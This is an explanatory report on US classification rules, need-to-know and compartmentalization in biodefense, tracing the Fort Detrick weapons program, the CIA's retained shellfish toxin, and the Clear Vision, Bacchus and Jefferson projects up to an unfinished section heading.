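# Need-to-know and compartmentalization in US biodefense, and in government testing of AI for biological risk

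## What are clearances, compartments and need-to-know?

The United States government uses two rules, need-to-know and compartmentalization, to limit who may see its secrets. Under need-to-know, even a trusted official may see a secret only if their task requires it. Compartmentalization gives a set of secrets its own access list, and even trusted officials who are not on the list may not see them. Both rules developed in work on military plans, codes and nuclear weapons. They also cover part of US biodefense, which is the work of detecting, preventing and treating deliberate attacks with disease. More recently, they have been applied to part of the government's testing of AI models for biological risk.

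### The three levels, and who sets them

*Executive Order 13526*, issued by President Obama in 2009 and still in force, sets the rules for classification, the marking of government information by the damage its disclosure could do. The head of the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that supervises the system, restated these rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

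Information is classified Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories. The categories that matter most to biodefense are scientific matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. The text of the executive order on classification favors openness. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify information should not classify it, and one in doubt about the level should choose the lower. Nobody may classify information to hide a crime or spare an agency embarrassment. Classification usually expires within 10 years, and within 25 at most, though information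 that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of a weapon of mass destruction can stay classified for longer.

Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and certain officials below them may make the initial decision to classify information, a power known as original classification authority. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports that 19 agencies had 1,661 delegations of this authority, 694 of them at the Top Secret level. At one agency, four holders had not used it in nearly 15 years. According to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Academies study, President George W. Bush extended the authority to the civilian agencies closest to biology (the Department of Health and Human Services, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection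 Agency) only after the attacks of September 2001.

### How a marking spreads

A person who paraphrases or summarizes classified information in a new document must carry over its existing marking. This is called derivative classification, and most clearance holders may do it without original classification authority. If the new document draws on several sources, it takes the longest secrecy period among them. Writers mark each portion separately and mark the whole document at the highest level found in any portion, so one Secret sentence makes a ten-page report Secret, even if every other paragraph is marked "unclassified". A briefing slide that reuses that sentence is Secret too. Under Obama's order, writers must move a small classified portion into a separate addendum where they can.

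Staff also use classification guides to decide how to mark documents. A guide, approved by a senior official, lists which elements of a subject staff must classify, at what level and for how long. A laboratory scientist looks up a result in the guide and marks the document accordingly, so the official's decision applies to documents the official will never read. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit group that follows government secrecy, counted more than two thousand guides in use when Obama signed the order.

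In fiscal year 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine classification guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency with a compliant guide, none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed.

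The oversight office counted 39,240 original classification decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones in fiscal year 2016, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one, according to Price (2017) in *National Archives*. These totals count each act of marking, so the same secret can be counted more than once. At one agency that inspectors visited in 2024, most of the hundreds of classified documents it had reported were email replies and forwards.

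### Why a clearance alone opens nothing

A clearance is an official finding that the government may trust a person with information up to a given level. Obama's order requires a clearance for access, along with a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. The order defines that need as a determination, made within the executive branch, that the recipient requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. In practice, whoever holds the document often makes that judgment.

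So a microbiologist with a Secret clearance cannot browse Secret reports on microbiology. Agencies are also supposed to establish that a job requires classified access before they start the clearance process. But the order also requires agency heads to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet all three conditions, and it normally allows one agency to pass another's classified information to a third without asking. The originating agency can prevent this by marking the document as requiring its prior consent.

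Access to the most sensitive material is restricted further. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence that could expose sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques an agency uses to gather it. Special access programs similarly protect other secrets, such as military technology. Only a few officials may create such a program, including the secretaries of defense, energy and homeland security and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level will not protect it. They must keep the number of programs to an absolute minimum and the number of people in each one reasonably small. For an extraordinarily sensitive program, an agency head may limit the oversight office's access to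 the office's director.

A person must be "read in" to a compartment before they can see its material. A security officer checks that the person is eligible and needs the material, briefs them on what the compartment protects, has them sign a further agreement and adds their name to the access list. A Top Secret clearance makes a person a candidate for a read-in but does not itself give them access. Two scientists in the same office with the same clearance can belong to different compartments, and neither may tell the other what theirs contains.

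### What a cleared scientist signs

The basic document is Standard Form 312, the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement. A pamphlet from the Department of Defense (1989) introduced it to defence staff as the replacement for an earlier form, and included the laws behind it and a sample of the accompanying security briefing. The signer promises not to give classified information to anyone who isn't authorized to receive it, and to check with an official when unsure whether something is classified. The promise has no end date, so it still applies after the signer's job and clearance end.

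People who enter intelligence compartments sign a second agreement, which requires them to submit any writing that touches on compartmented material to the government before showing it to an outsider. This is called prepublication review, and some agencies ask the same of all their staff. For a scientist, it can cover journal articles, conference talks and a memoir written in retirement. Agencies reported the equivalent of only 58 full-time staff working on prepublication review across the government in fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office.

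Under Obama's order, people who breach the rules, even through negligence, can be reprimanded, suspended without pay, dismissed or stripped of access without a trial. This applies to contractors and grant holders as well as government employees. Officials who classify information in violation of the order face the same penalties. Criminal liability comes from separate statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917, which allows up to ten years in prison for wilfully passing national defence information to someone not entitled to it.

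### Nuclear data and biology

Unlike the information discussed so far, nuclear weapons data is classified without an official deciding to classify it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is "born classified", meaning it counts as secret from the moment it exists. It has its own label, Restricted Data, and Obama's order does not change the rules for it. The National Academies explained that the "born classified" rule can apply even to privately funded research outside the national laboratories.

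Biology has no equivalent. Information qualifies for classification only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced, which in practice means work in government laboratories or under government contract. The order also forbids classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. The National Academies noted one exception that could affect biotechnology. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can impose secrecy on a patent application even when a private person or company owns the invention outright.

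The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes an episode that shows how little control the government has otherwise. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply when an assistant secretary of health wrote to object. The journal delayed publication, and its representatives met officials to hear their specific concerns. It then printed the article as originally accepted, with a commentary.

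There are practical reasons for the difference. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a state can guard the material as well as the knowledge, and the secrecy hinders few civilian researchers. Medicine and biological weapons rely on largely the same science. Biology also produces a large volume of research. In 2004 the National Academies put the output of the American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals alone at 6,000 papers a year. A born-secret rule for biology would require sorting through that volume, and it would apply to people with little experience of working with security agencies.

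### Fundamental research and the grey zone

President Reagan set the boundary for university science in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive followed a dispute over whether open American science was helping the Soviet military. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had concluded that much technology was leaking but that universities and open publication contributed little to it.

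The directive covers federally funded fundamental research, which is basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Those results are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government is to use classification, and the funding agency should decide whether the work needs it before awarding the grant or contract. The agency must also review its grants periodically. Unclassified research carries no restrictions on its conduct or reporting, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

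That last clause makes the choice less clear than it looks. Soon after Reagan signed the directive, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed to a loophole in it and its cover memorandum. Export control law is the obvious candidate, because it restricts technical information as well as goods. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea 2006), a report for Congress, explained that export rules exempt fundamental research only if the government does not review the results before publication. A university that agrees to let an agency vet its papers may therefore lose the exemption. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive's policy in November 2001, and the Department of Defense repeated it for contracted research in a memorandum that universities circulate as AAU's *DOD Reaffirms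 that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

The larger complication is unclassified information that the government still restricts. By the mid-2000s, agencies were using dozens of labels for "sensitive but unclassified" material, some based on statute and others on habit. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and Security* called this far more problematic than classification, whose rules were at least understood. It urged the government to place strict controls, or "high fences", around narrow areas and drop controls on the rest. The government instead standardized the labels through a 2010 executive order, which created a single category, controlled unclassified information (CUI), for unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect.

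Nobody needs a clearance to see controlled unclassified information (CUI), but its holders may not publish it freely. The CUI label is also in tension with the 1985 directive, which allows limits on unclassified fundamental research only by statute, because a regulation or a policy is enough to apply the label. At the end of fiscal year 2024, half of the agencies that the Information Security Oversight Office tracked had finished their CUI policies, including the Department of Defense. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish at the end of 2029. A scientist who works with two agencies may well find that they handle the same kind of document differently.

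### The main biodefense bodies

Several agencies share responsibility for US biodefense. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, leads on medical research and public health, and the Department of Agriculture covers crops and livestock. The Army's main biodefense laboratory is the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The Department of Homeland Security has the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center on the same site. In 2004 the National Academies also listed the intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and DARPA as significant sponsors, and noted that DARPA's research in the field was unclassified.

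### A worked example

Suppose that a microbiologist at a defence laboratory tests a type of air sampler that several cities use, and finds that it misses what it should catch under a common working condition. The sponsoring agency classified the project at the outset, and its classification guide lists performance gaps in detectors already in use as Secret. Her result is therefore Secret as soon as she writes it down. If the guide did not cover such gaps, she would have to protect the result as if it were classified and send it to the responsible agency, which would have 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

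At this stage her two cleared teammates and the programme manager may see the finding. The virologist next door holds the same clearance but may not see it, because his vaccine project does not depend on it. The graduate student who built the test chamber may keep his drawings, which are unclassified, but he cannot learn what the test showed because he has no clearance.

Next she writes the report, marking the description of the sampler unclassified and the gap Secret, which makes the whole document Secret. The manufacturer's engineers may read it if they hold clearances and are assigned to fix the fault, but the company's sales staff may not. If she thinks the marking is wrong, she may challenge it, first inside the agency and then before an interagency appeals panel. An appeal could take a while. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals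 waiting in August 2026, over half of which had reached it because an agency missed a deadline.

The report then reaches an intelligence analyst at another agency, who needs it for an assessment of foreign threats. He also has a compartmented report, from a human source, that a foreign group has been asking about the same sampler. He combines the two in a Top Secret assessment inside the source's compartment. Policymakers on the access list can read the assessment, but the microbiologist cannot, even though her result makes up half of it. He may still ask her about the Secret half, as long as his questions don't reveal anything from the compartmented report.

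The official who runs a city's samplers may have the most practical use for the finding, but she has no clearance to read it. The agency could sponsor her for a clearance or prepare a less sensitive version. Obama's order also lets an agency head disclose classified information to uncleared people in an emergency, but only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A known weakness would probably not qualify if there were no sign of an attack.

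Meanwhile, a university team buys the same sampler with private money and finds the same gap. Classification rules don't cover their result, so they can publish it. The microbiologist can read their paper like anyone else, but she is not allowed to tell them that they are right.

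## How did the US offensive weapons program shape biodefense secrecy?

Between 1942 and 1969 the United States ran a program to develop biological weapons, centred on Fort Detrick in Maryland. Civilian microbiologists founded the program and advised it until it closed. Vogel's (2021) University of Minnesota dissertation, *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, draws on the scientists' own papers to trace how they dealt with military secrecy. They argued against secrecy when it kept them from publishing, but relied on it when colleagues criticized the weapons.

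### Civilians build Camp Detrick

In 1933 an Army doctor, Leon Fox, argued that germs would make impractical weapons, and most American officers agreed. In the autumn of 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee began secretly reexamining the question for the military, led by E. B. Fred, a soil bacteriologist at the University of Wisconsin. In December 1942 Fred's colleague Ira Baldwin attended a meeting on whether anyone could grow dangerous microbes in large quantities. Many of those present doubted it, but Baldwin, who specialized in growing harmless microbes in bulk, was sure it was possible. A few weeks later he was organizing a team to try it.

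He chose a small National Guard airfield near Frederick, Maryland, close enough to Washington for officials to visit but far enough away for secrecy and safety. The site became known as Camp Detrick and grew quickly. The Army's Chemical Warfare Service took it over from a joint civilian and military body in 1944, and by the end of the war thousands of people worked there.

Fred's committee adopted the War Department's classification rules. Its members needed clearances, and each had to read and sign a copy of the Espionage Act. Such secrecy was new to microbiologists, who built their careers by publishing papers and often exchanged bacterial cultures.

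The program also made its scientists share more with each other than some of them wanted. Scientists normally keep unfinished work from their rivals, but the program demanded regular reports from the roughly two dozen university projects it funded. I. Forest Huddleson of Michigan State developed a vaccine against brucellosis, a livestock disease that also infects people. He supplied doses and reported his results, but left out details that a rival would need to copy the vaccine. In 1944 the program gave his project to a Detrick team led by a rival, and Huddleson threatened to withhold the vaccine unless he was promised sole credit after the war. Fred and others placated him, but the Army still did not know his method when it wrote its official history in 1947.

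Detrick's plant scientists worried about losing credit to outsiders. In late 1944 they heard that researchers at the Department of Agriculture had unknowingly repeated some of their work on plant-killing chemicals and planned to publish the results. They could not warn the other group because the existence of their project was secret. The program's scientific advisers stopped the paper through a voluntary wartime arrangement in which journal editors sent sensitive manuscripts to a committee of experts, where Fred was the censor for bacteriology. To protect the Detrick scientists' credit, the advisers then suggested that journals accept Detrick's papers during the war and print them afterwards with the original date of receipt, but telling the editors about the work would have broken the need-to-know rule.

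### Publishing from a secret laboratory

The public learned of the program in early 1946 from a report by George Merck, the pharmaceutical executive who had led its civilian side. The report was only a few pages long, while the government's 1945 account of the physics of the atomic bomb filled a book.

Detrick's scientists had expected to publish freely once the war ended. Instead, each paper had to pass a reviewer who held a clearance and knew enough biology to judge it, which caused long delays. They still published 146 papers and one book in 1946 and 1947. By Vogel's count, the published pages came to about a quarter of the pages in Detrick's internal reports. The scientists published nothing on munitions or mass production, but they wrote at length about airborne infection despite its military uses, probably because Theodor Rosebury, who directed that research, had prepared his manuscripts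 early. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest reviewers held back the most directly military work and let much of the biology through.

Secrecy tightened in late 1947, as officials came to see the program as a political embarrassment. Virtually all information on biological warfare had been Top Secret since 1944, but staff had ignored the most burdensome procedures during the war and now had to follow them. By then Baldwin chaired the Pentagon's advisory committee on biological warfare, which was called "Committee X" to conceal its subject. He recalled in 1951 that even the abbreviation "BW" had been Top Secret, and that officials had put the same marking on documents already released to the public. His committee wrote a more lenient classification policy, which the Pentagon adopted and was still using in 1951.

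The committee was mainly worried about hiring. It estimated in 1947 that an effective program would need 500 to 600 technically trained people. Universities and public health laboratories wanted the same microbiologists and would let them publish. The nuclear weapons laboratories had a similar problem, but they had far larger budgets and dominated whole fields of physics, so they could set up their own classified journals and conferences. Detrick had neither advantage and let its scientists keep publishing in ordinary journals.

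From the early 1950s until 1969, Detrick typically published 55 to 80 papers a year. Some described infections in laboratory animals in detail, but they did not discuss weapons, and the authors' affiliation was usually the only sign of a military connection. Few scientists gained much from this. Of the 1,202 people who signed Detrick papers between 1946 and 1971, almost half signed only one, while 21 people signed more than half of the papers. A 1965 Detrick report complained that staff overvalued journals, when an internal report could sometimes reach more readers. The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 1968 that only about 15 percent of Detrick's papers were cleared for publication, but he gave no direct source.

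### Advisers and dissenters

Baldwin returned to the University of Wisconsin in 1945 but advised the government for almost 25 years. His clearance and contacts gave him more influence than his position as a consultant would suggest. In 1952 most of Detrick's senior scientists were considering resigning over what they saw as heavy-handed military management. Baldwin urged the Army's chief scientist to give their research more independence, and the Army reluctantly followed his advice. Meanwhile, he was helping to find university jobs for those who had already decided to leave.

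Baldwin and a circle of advisers who called themselves "friends of Detrick" wanted scientists to publish more of their results, but they also wanted less public discussion of biological warfare. They feared that public debate would lead to an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for microbiology. Many of them held senior posts in the Society of American Bacteriologists, the field's main professional body, where they used secrecy to suppress criticism. They could dismiss critics who lacked security clearances as ignorant of the facts without having to disclose those facts.

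Rosebury co-wrote an influential report on germ weapons in 1942 and worked at Detrick during the war. He then became a critic of the program, but he could not use his inside knowledge in public. In his talks and his book *Peace or Pestilence* (1949), he kept to published sources and had to be able to prove that his information came from them. He explained in a letter that year that he could not mention even a harmless piece of secret research unless he knew it had been published. The political climate of the McCarthy era drove him to stop campaigning, and he resumed only in the 1960s.

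By then, other critics had found arguments that did not depend on secret information. In the late 1940s the biologist Joshua Lederberg had worried that officials could always win a debate by appealing to what they alone knew. In 1968 he warned that nobody could predict the ecological effects of releasing a new microbe, a fair argument regardless of what Detrick was doing. Reports by the United Nations and the World Health Organization drew on the open literature, including papers by weapons scientists. Detrick's supporters struggled to reply because the rules also stopped them from citing secret work in public.

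### Japanese data and tests on American cities

Japan had its own biological weapons program during the war. In 1937 a military doctor, Shirō Ishii, organized Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria. The unit carried out brutal experiments on people and tried to spread plague and other diseases among the Chinese population. Historians have described a postwar bargain in which American officials shielded Ishii's group from prosecution in return for its data. The subtitle of Sheldon Harris's history of the Japanese program, *Factories of Death*, refers to an "American Cover-Up". A public trial would have exposed both the experiments and the American interest in them.

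The US program also ran open-air tests on American cities. In 1950 it released *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium used as a stand-in for a weapon, at San Francisco. Time magazine reported in 1975 that scientists had released a harmless imitation of a poison on two New York subway lines without telling city officials. The scientists concluded that the subway had no defence against such an attack, but city officials could not act on this finding because they did not know about the test. In 1977 the Army published a two-volume account of its biological warfare activities.

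The tests still caused resentment around 1981, when Riley Housewright, Detrick's former scientific director, wrote a memo about the San Francisco test. In it, he attacked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against the program, as "not a microbiologist".

### Nixon ends the offensive program

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969. Vogel attributes the decision to public protest and to officials' growing acceptance of the argument that a nuclear power would be foolish to develop cheaper means of mass destruction. Secrecy had also made it hard for the program's advocates to build political support before the National Security Council reviewed it.

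Nixon's second announcement, on February 14, 1970, covered toxins, which are poisons made by living things. He ordered the destruction of toxin weapons and of any toxin stocks not needed for defensive research. The military destroyed its stockpiles. In April 1972 the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but allows defensive work.

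Defensive and offensive research can involve the same experiments and often differ only in purpose. Outsiders cannot easily judge the purpose of work they are not allowed to see. Soviet officials partly justified their own secret offensive program by citing their suspicions of Detrick.

### The toxin the CIA kept

Nixon's order also applied to a stock of agents that few people knew about. Since 1952 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had paid the Army's Special Operations Division at Detrick about $3 million in total to develop and store poisons and disease agents for covert use. In September 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church held hearings on what had happened to this stock. The Church Committee's hearing record, *Intelligence Activities* (1976), contains testimony from William Colby, then the CIA's director, that the project was marked by "extreme compartmentation" from the start.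 Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for it, and they kept few records.

In January 1970 Detrick's six laboratories received an order to list all their biological agents and munitions. A Pentagon official told the Church Committee that later messages added toxins. The CIA's stock did not appear on Detrick's list. Nathan Gordon, head of the CIA's chemistry branch, noted this in a draft memorandum to the agency's director, Richard Helms, dated two days after Nixon's toxin announcement. In the draft, Gordon offered to move the stock to a private laboratory in Baltimore if Helms wanted to keep it. The deputy who was supposed to sign the memorandum never did, and Helms said he never saw it.

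Helms and the deputy, Thomas Karamessines, both recalled giving clear instructions for the Army to destroy the CIA's stock. According to Defense Department records, the Army did so, except for the shellfish toxin. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported that Gordon had moved the toxin to a CIA storeroom in Washington. Colby testified that the branch chief had decided this himself, after talking to the officer in charge of the project, because the toxin was so difficult and expensive to make. When the branch chief's superior later told him to have Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, he passed on the order but left out the toxin. Neither he nor the project officer told their superior that they had kept it.

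Gordon, however, told the Church Committee that nobody had ever informed him that Helms or Karamessines wanted the stock destroyed. Both accounts could be true if his superior passed on the instruction without saying where it came from.

The toxin stayed in the storeroom for five years. In the spring of 1975, after Colby had repeatedly told staff to report questionable past activities, an officer came forward about the Detrick project. On May 20, a search of a little-used vault turned up about 11 grams of the toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. Gordon remembered accepting only five grams. The project officer at first could not recall how any of it got there. Colby conceded that keeping the toxin had violated Nixon's order and that the CIA had done no research on it while it was stored.

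The missing paperwork is harder to interpret. Colby testified that the head of the CIA's technical division had destroyed some records before he retired. In a letter read to the Church Committee the next day, Colby explained that he had been thinking of records on drugs and on bacteriological and chemical agents in general, so his testimony does not establish that anyone destroyed files on the toxin.

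The branch chief belonged to the compartment and had received an order to destroy the stock, so compartmentalization does not explain why he disobeyed, but it helps explain why nobody caught him. The Army could not notice that the toxin was missing from a list that had never included the CIA's stock. Within the CIA, the few others who knew about the project believed the Army had destroyed everything, and no record confirmed or contradicted them.

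Poor management also played a part. Senator Walter Mondale complained that neither the committee nor the CIA could find any written order within the agency to look for toxins or destroy them. Colby admitted that controls had existed but had not been applied. Helms called the episode "an aberration", but with so few records, the committee had little way to check this.

### What the defensive program inherited

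The easiest link to document between the two programs is their shared site, Detrick. Military scientists have done defensive research there since 1969, and the National Cancer Institute sponsored work there in the 1970s. Some laboratory practices lasted too. Detrick set up its Safety Division partly to protect secrecy, because an escaped germ could have revealed what the camp was doing. Under its postwar director, Arnold Wedum, the division developed containment equipment and rules that civilian laboratories adopted. Wedum later wrote about laboratory hazards in the cancer program.

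The evidence about other staff is less complete. Leaders of the American Society for Microbiology, as the bacteriologists' society was by then called, saw the cuts at Detrick after 1969 as a professional catastrophe. Some former weapons staff stayed in government. Charles Senseney, who had worked in the Special Operations Division, still worked for the Defense Department when he testified to the Church Committee in 1975. Lederberg advised the government on biodefense in the 1990s, but he had criticized the weapons program, so his career is poor evidence that Detrick's attitudes survived.

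Roughly three-quarters of the about 6,150 laboratory notebooks that Detrick's scientists filled between 1943 and 1971 also survive. They are unclassified but closed to the public. For its 2014 report on the base's environmental history, the Army Corps of Engineers consulted documents that were still classified.

The classification rules are harder to trace. The general system of markings and clearances took roughly its present form in the early 1950s, when the Pentagon was also using the policy written by Baldwin's committee. A historian would have to compare that policy with the guides for later defensive research to show that it shaped them.

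Detrick's history only partly supports the looser claim that biodefense agencies inherited a culture of treating data on dangerous agents as secret. Its scientists published research on airborne infection until 1947. Officials then withheld most of this research for about 15 years, but in the 1960s they helped organize open conferences on it to interest civilian scientists. Vogel finds that political embarrassment and the need for scientific support generally drove these reversals more than fear of what an enemy might learn.

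In early 2002, after news reports described declassified Detrick documents as "cookbooks" for biological weapons, the George W. Bush administration reclassified some and removed others from public view at the National Archives. Officials had let the public read the same documents before the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, so the withdrawal may have been a response to those events rather than an old habit. A stronger case for an inherited culture of secrecy would need evidence of how it was passed on, such as training materials or interviews with people who worked at Detrick both before and after 1969.

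## Why is some defensive biology classified?

Officials today justify secrecy by pointing to current enemies, whatever habits biodefense agencies inherited from Detrick. Scientists who study a possible attack have to work out where the country's defenses would fail. Their report may list which detectors would miss a release, which vaccines would not work and where the response would stall. It may also show how much American spies know about a foreign program. An attacker who obtained the report could use it to choose a weapon and a target.

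On September 4, 2001, after a newspaper had revealed several secret projects, a reporter asked Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke why the government had hidden the work. Clarke answered that certain countries were "trying to do very bad things" and that the less they learned about American research, the better. She added that intelligence activities tend to remain secret (U.S. Department of Defense, *News Briefing*, 2001).

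Gerald Epstein, a security specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told a House subcommittee in March 2007 that biology should keep its strong tradition of openness, with some exceptions (Epstein 2007, *Biodefense in the Department of Homeland Security FY08 Science and Technology Budget*). He said the United States did not want its program to become "the R&D program or the targeting staff for Al Qaeda". A terrorist group could use research results to make a weapon and a list of weaknesses to decide where to use it.

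### Four kinds of secret

This reasoning covers vulnerabilities, the properties of disease agents, intelligence and operational plans, but it does not support secrecy equally well for all four.

It is easy to justify keeping a vulnerability secret until it is fixed. In 2001 the Pentagon wanted to know whether its anthrax vaccine would work against an altered strain that Russian scientists had described. If the vaccine had failed, publishing the result would have told an enemy which strain to use, long before a better vaccine was ready. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), the New York Times investigation that prompted Clarke's briefing, reported that many officials opposed international inspections of biodefense sites for the same reason. They argued that inspections would give adversaries "a road map" to the country's most serious weaknesses.

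The justification fades once someone fixes the weakness, or once outsiders can find it for themselves. It also applies better to technical details than to a system's overall performance. Epstein testified in an open hearing about the limits of BioWatch, a network of air samplers in some American cities. He said officials would have waited for cases of disease before responding fully to an alarm. He also called it an open question whether the system could ever give them enough confidence to distribute drugs across a whole city. Congress needed to know about such limits to decide how much to spend on the system.

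The case for classification is weakest for the properties of disease agents, such as whether a microbe resists a particular vaccine. Other laboratories can often measure the same property, and doctors need much of the same knowledge. Epstein warned that restricting this knowledge could have serious consequences, because disease kills millions of people every year. There was little left to protect about the altered anthrax, because its Russian creators had described it at a conference in 1995 and in a journal in 1997.

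In *Biosecurity and Secrecy Policy*, a 2006 law article, Gorman defended tighter control of scientific information. He argued that open publication can spare terrorists the work of doing their own research, and that the necessary laboratory equipment is available nearly everywhere. He saw limits on information as a logical extension of the rules on handling dangerous microbes, which few scientists had opposed. One of his examples was the 1918 influenza virus, whose genetic sequence scientists published in 2005. Supporters of publication considered the risk acceptable partly because Americans had some immunity, a comprehensive health system and stocks of vaccine. Gorman objected that people in poorer countries might have none of these. His objection is a reason for caution but a poor basis for classification, because officials may classify information only if its release would damage US national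 security.

There is a strong case for classifying intelligence, because disclosure can deprive an agency of a source it cannot replace. In the late 1990s the CIA had reports that at least one country was trying to buy small germ bombs of Soviet design. Publishing those reports would have warned the buyer and might have helped identify the informant. This is a reason to classify the reports and their origin, but not a laboratory measurement that would be the same no matter who informed the agency.

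Operational plans set out who would do what after an attack. An attacker who knew the timing of the response or the location of supplies could plan around them, so officials have good reason to keep those details secret. But many of the people who would carry out the plans have no clearance. Epstein noted that users of homeland security technology include police officers, emergency medical technicians and subway train operators, who work for local governments or private companies.

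Deterrence is another reason to disclose something about plans and capabilities. In March 2026 Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for chemical and biological defence policy, presented a strategy for deterring biological attacks. Tune (2026) reported in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* that the strategy includes telling adversaries explicitly that the United States can deny them the benefits of such an attack. Adversaries are less likely to believe that message if they know as little about American defences as Clarke wanted.

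### What the treaty permits

Secrecy causes a particular problem in biology because the legality of an experiment under the Biological Weapons Convention can depend on its purpose. The treaty's first article bars countries from developing, producing or keeping microbes or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as protecting people or preventing disease, justifies both the type and the quantity. It also bars them from developing weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in war. A country may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. The treaty sets no numerical limit on the amount.

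A visitor to a laboratory would see the same microbe and much of the same equipment whether the work was defensive or offensive. To judge its purpose, the visitor would need to know who ordered the experiment, how much material it required and what decision the result was meant to inform. In a classified project, all of this may be secret.

Miller and colleagues pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention neither defines defensive research nor provides any means of detecting violations. Governments can also easily claim a defensive purpose, as the Soviet Union and Iraq both did while they were building arsenals.

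Epstein told Congress that a 1989 US statute bans the same conduct as the treaty, in similar words, so any government employee or contractor who violated the treaty at work could face criminal prosecution. But prosecutors would have to learn about a secret project and show that its purpose was offensive, which would be difficult if the agency's own lawyers had approved it.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

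In September 2001, Miller and colleagues revealed projects that tested these definitions. The projects had begun under President Clinton, and the new Bush administration intended to expand the research.

The CIA started Clear Vision in 1997 to study how an enemy might deliver germs. It tried to find or buy a Soviet-designed germ bomb and failed, so it built a replica. It ran two sets of tests at Battelle, a military contractor, to measure how the device would spread its contents. Officials said the tests used simulants, harmless substances that behave like the germs in weapons, and that the replica lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb.

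Since the tests involved no dangerous microbes, the legal dispute was about the treaty's ban on weapons. The CIA's lawyers approved the replica because its purpose was defensive. White House staff learned of the project after it had started, and some doubted that the benefits justified the risks. A review by several departments, led by a White House lawyer, then concluded that the treaty allowed the work. Officials debated the question again after the tests ended in 2000 but could not agree. A State Department official argued that the treaty barred even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. The CIA maintained that it had the legal authority for such tests but closed the project in Clinton's last year in office.

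While the CIA was working on its replica, a Pentagon team built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts and supplies that anyone could buy. Later accounts call this project Bacchus. Pentagon officials told Miller and colleagues that it showed how easily a terrorist or a hostile state could build such a plant. At the U.S. Department of Defense briefing, Clarke said the team was studying "signatures", the signs that would reveal biological activity. She said she believed the aim was detection, but admitted that the subject was beyond her knowledge. The plant could have served both purposes. Clarke later clarified that it had produced only simulants.

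Project Jefferson, a Defense Intelligence Agency effort that began in 1997, was broader. Its staff studied the scientific literature and consulted experts to avoid being surprised by new weapons. Clarke said that the government had classified some of the project's details but not its existence. In 2001 the project took over a plan to recreate the altered Russian anthrax, which had resisted Russia's own vaccine in hamsters. American officials had asked Russia for a sample, which the Russians had repeatedly promised but never sent. The CIA had considered making the strain itself, but hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was turning the strain into a weapon. By September 2001 Pentagon lawyers had approved the plan. Clarke said that nobody in the United States had yet made the strain, and that the Defense Department planned to proceed after the remaining reviews and congressional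 briefings.

Officials disagreed about how well the research had been supervised. Clarke described a long series of legal reviews, consultations between agencies and briefings to Congress. A CIA spokesman said the agency had briefed the National Security Council staff and the congressional oversight committees on its work. But former senior Clinton officials told Miller and colleagues that the White House had not known the full scope of the research. The Pentagon had not told the White House about the Nevada plant, and nobody had briefed Clinton on any of the programs.

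These accounts are compatible if each agency reviewed its own projects and nobody reviewed them together. The lack of a joint review matters because foreign governments would probably have judged the projects as a group. Some officials acknowledged that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had built a model germ bomb and a germ factory and planned to make a more potent anthrax.

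### What the disclosures cost

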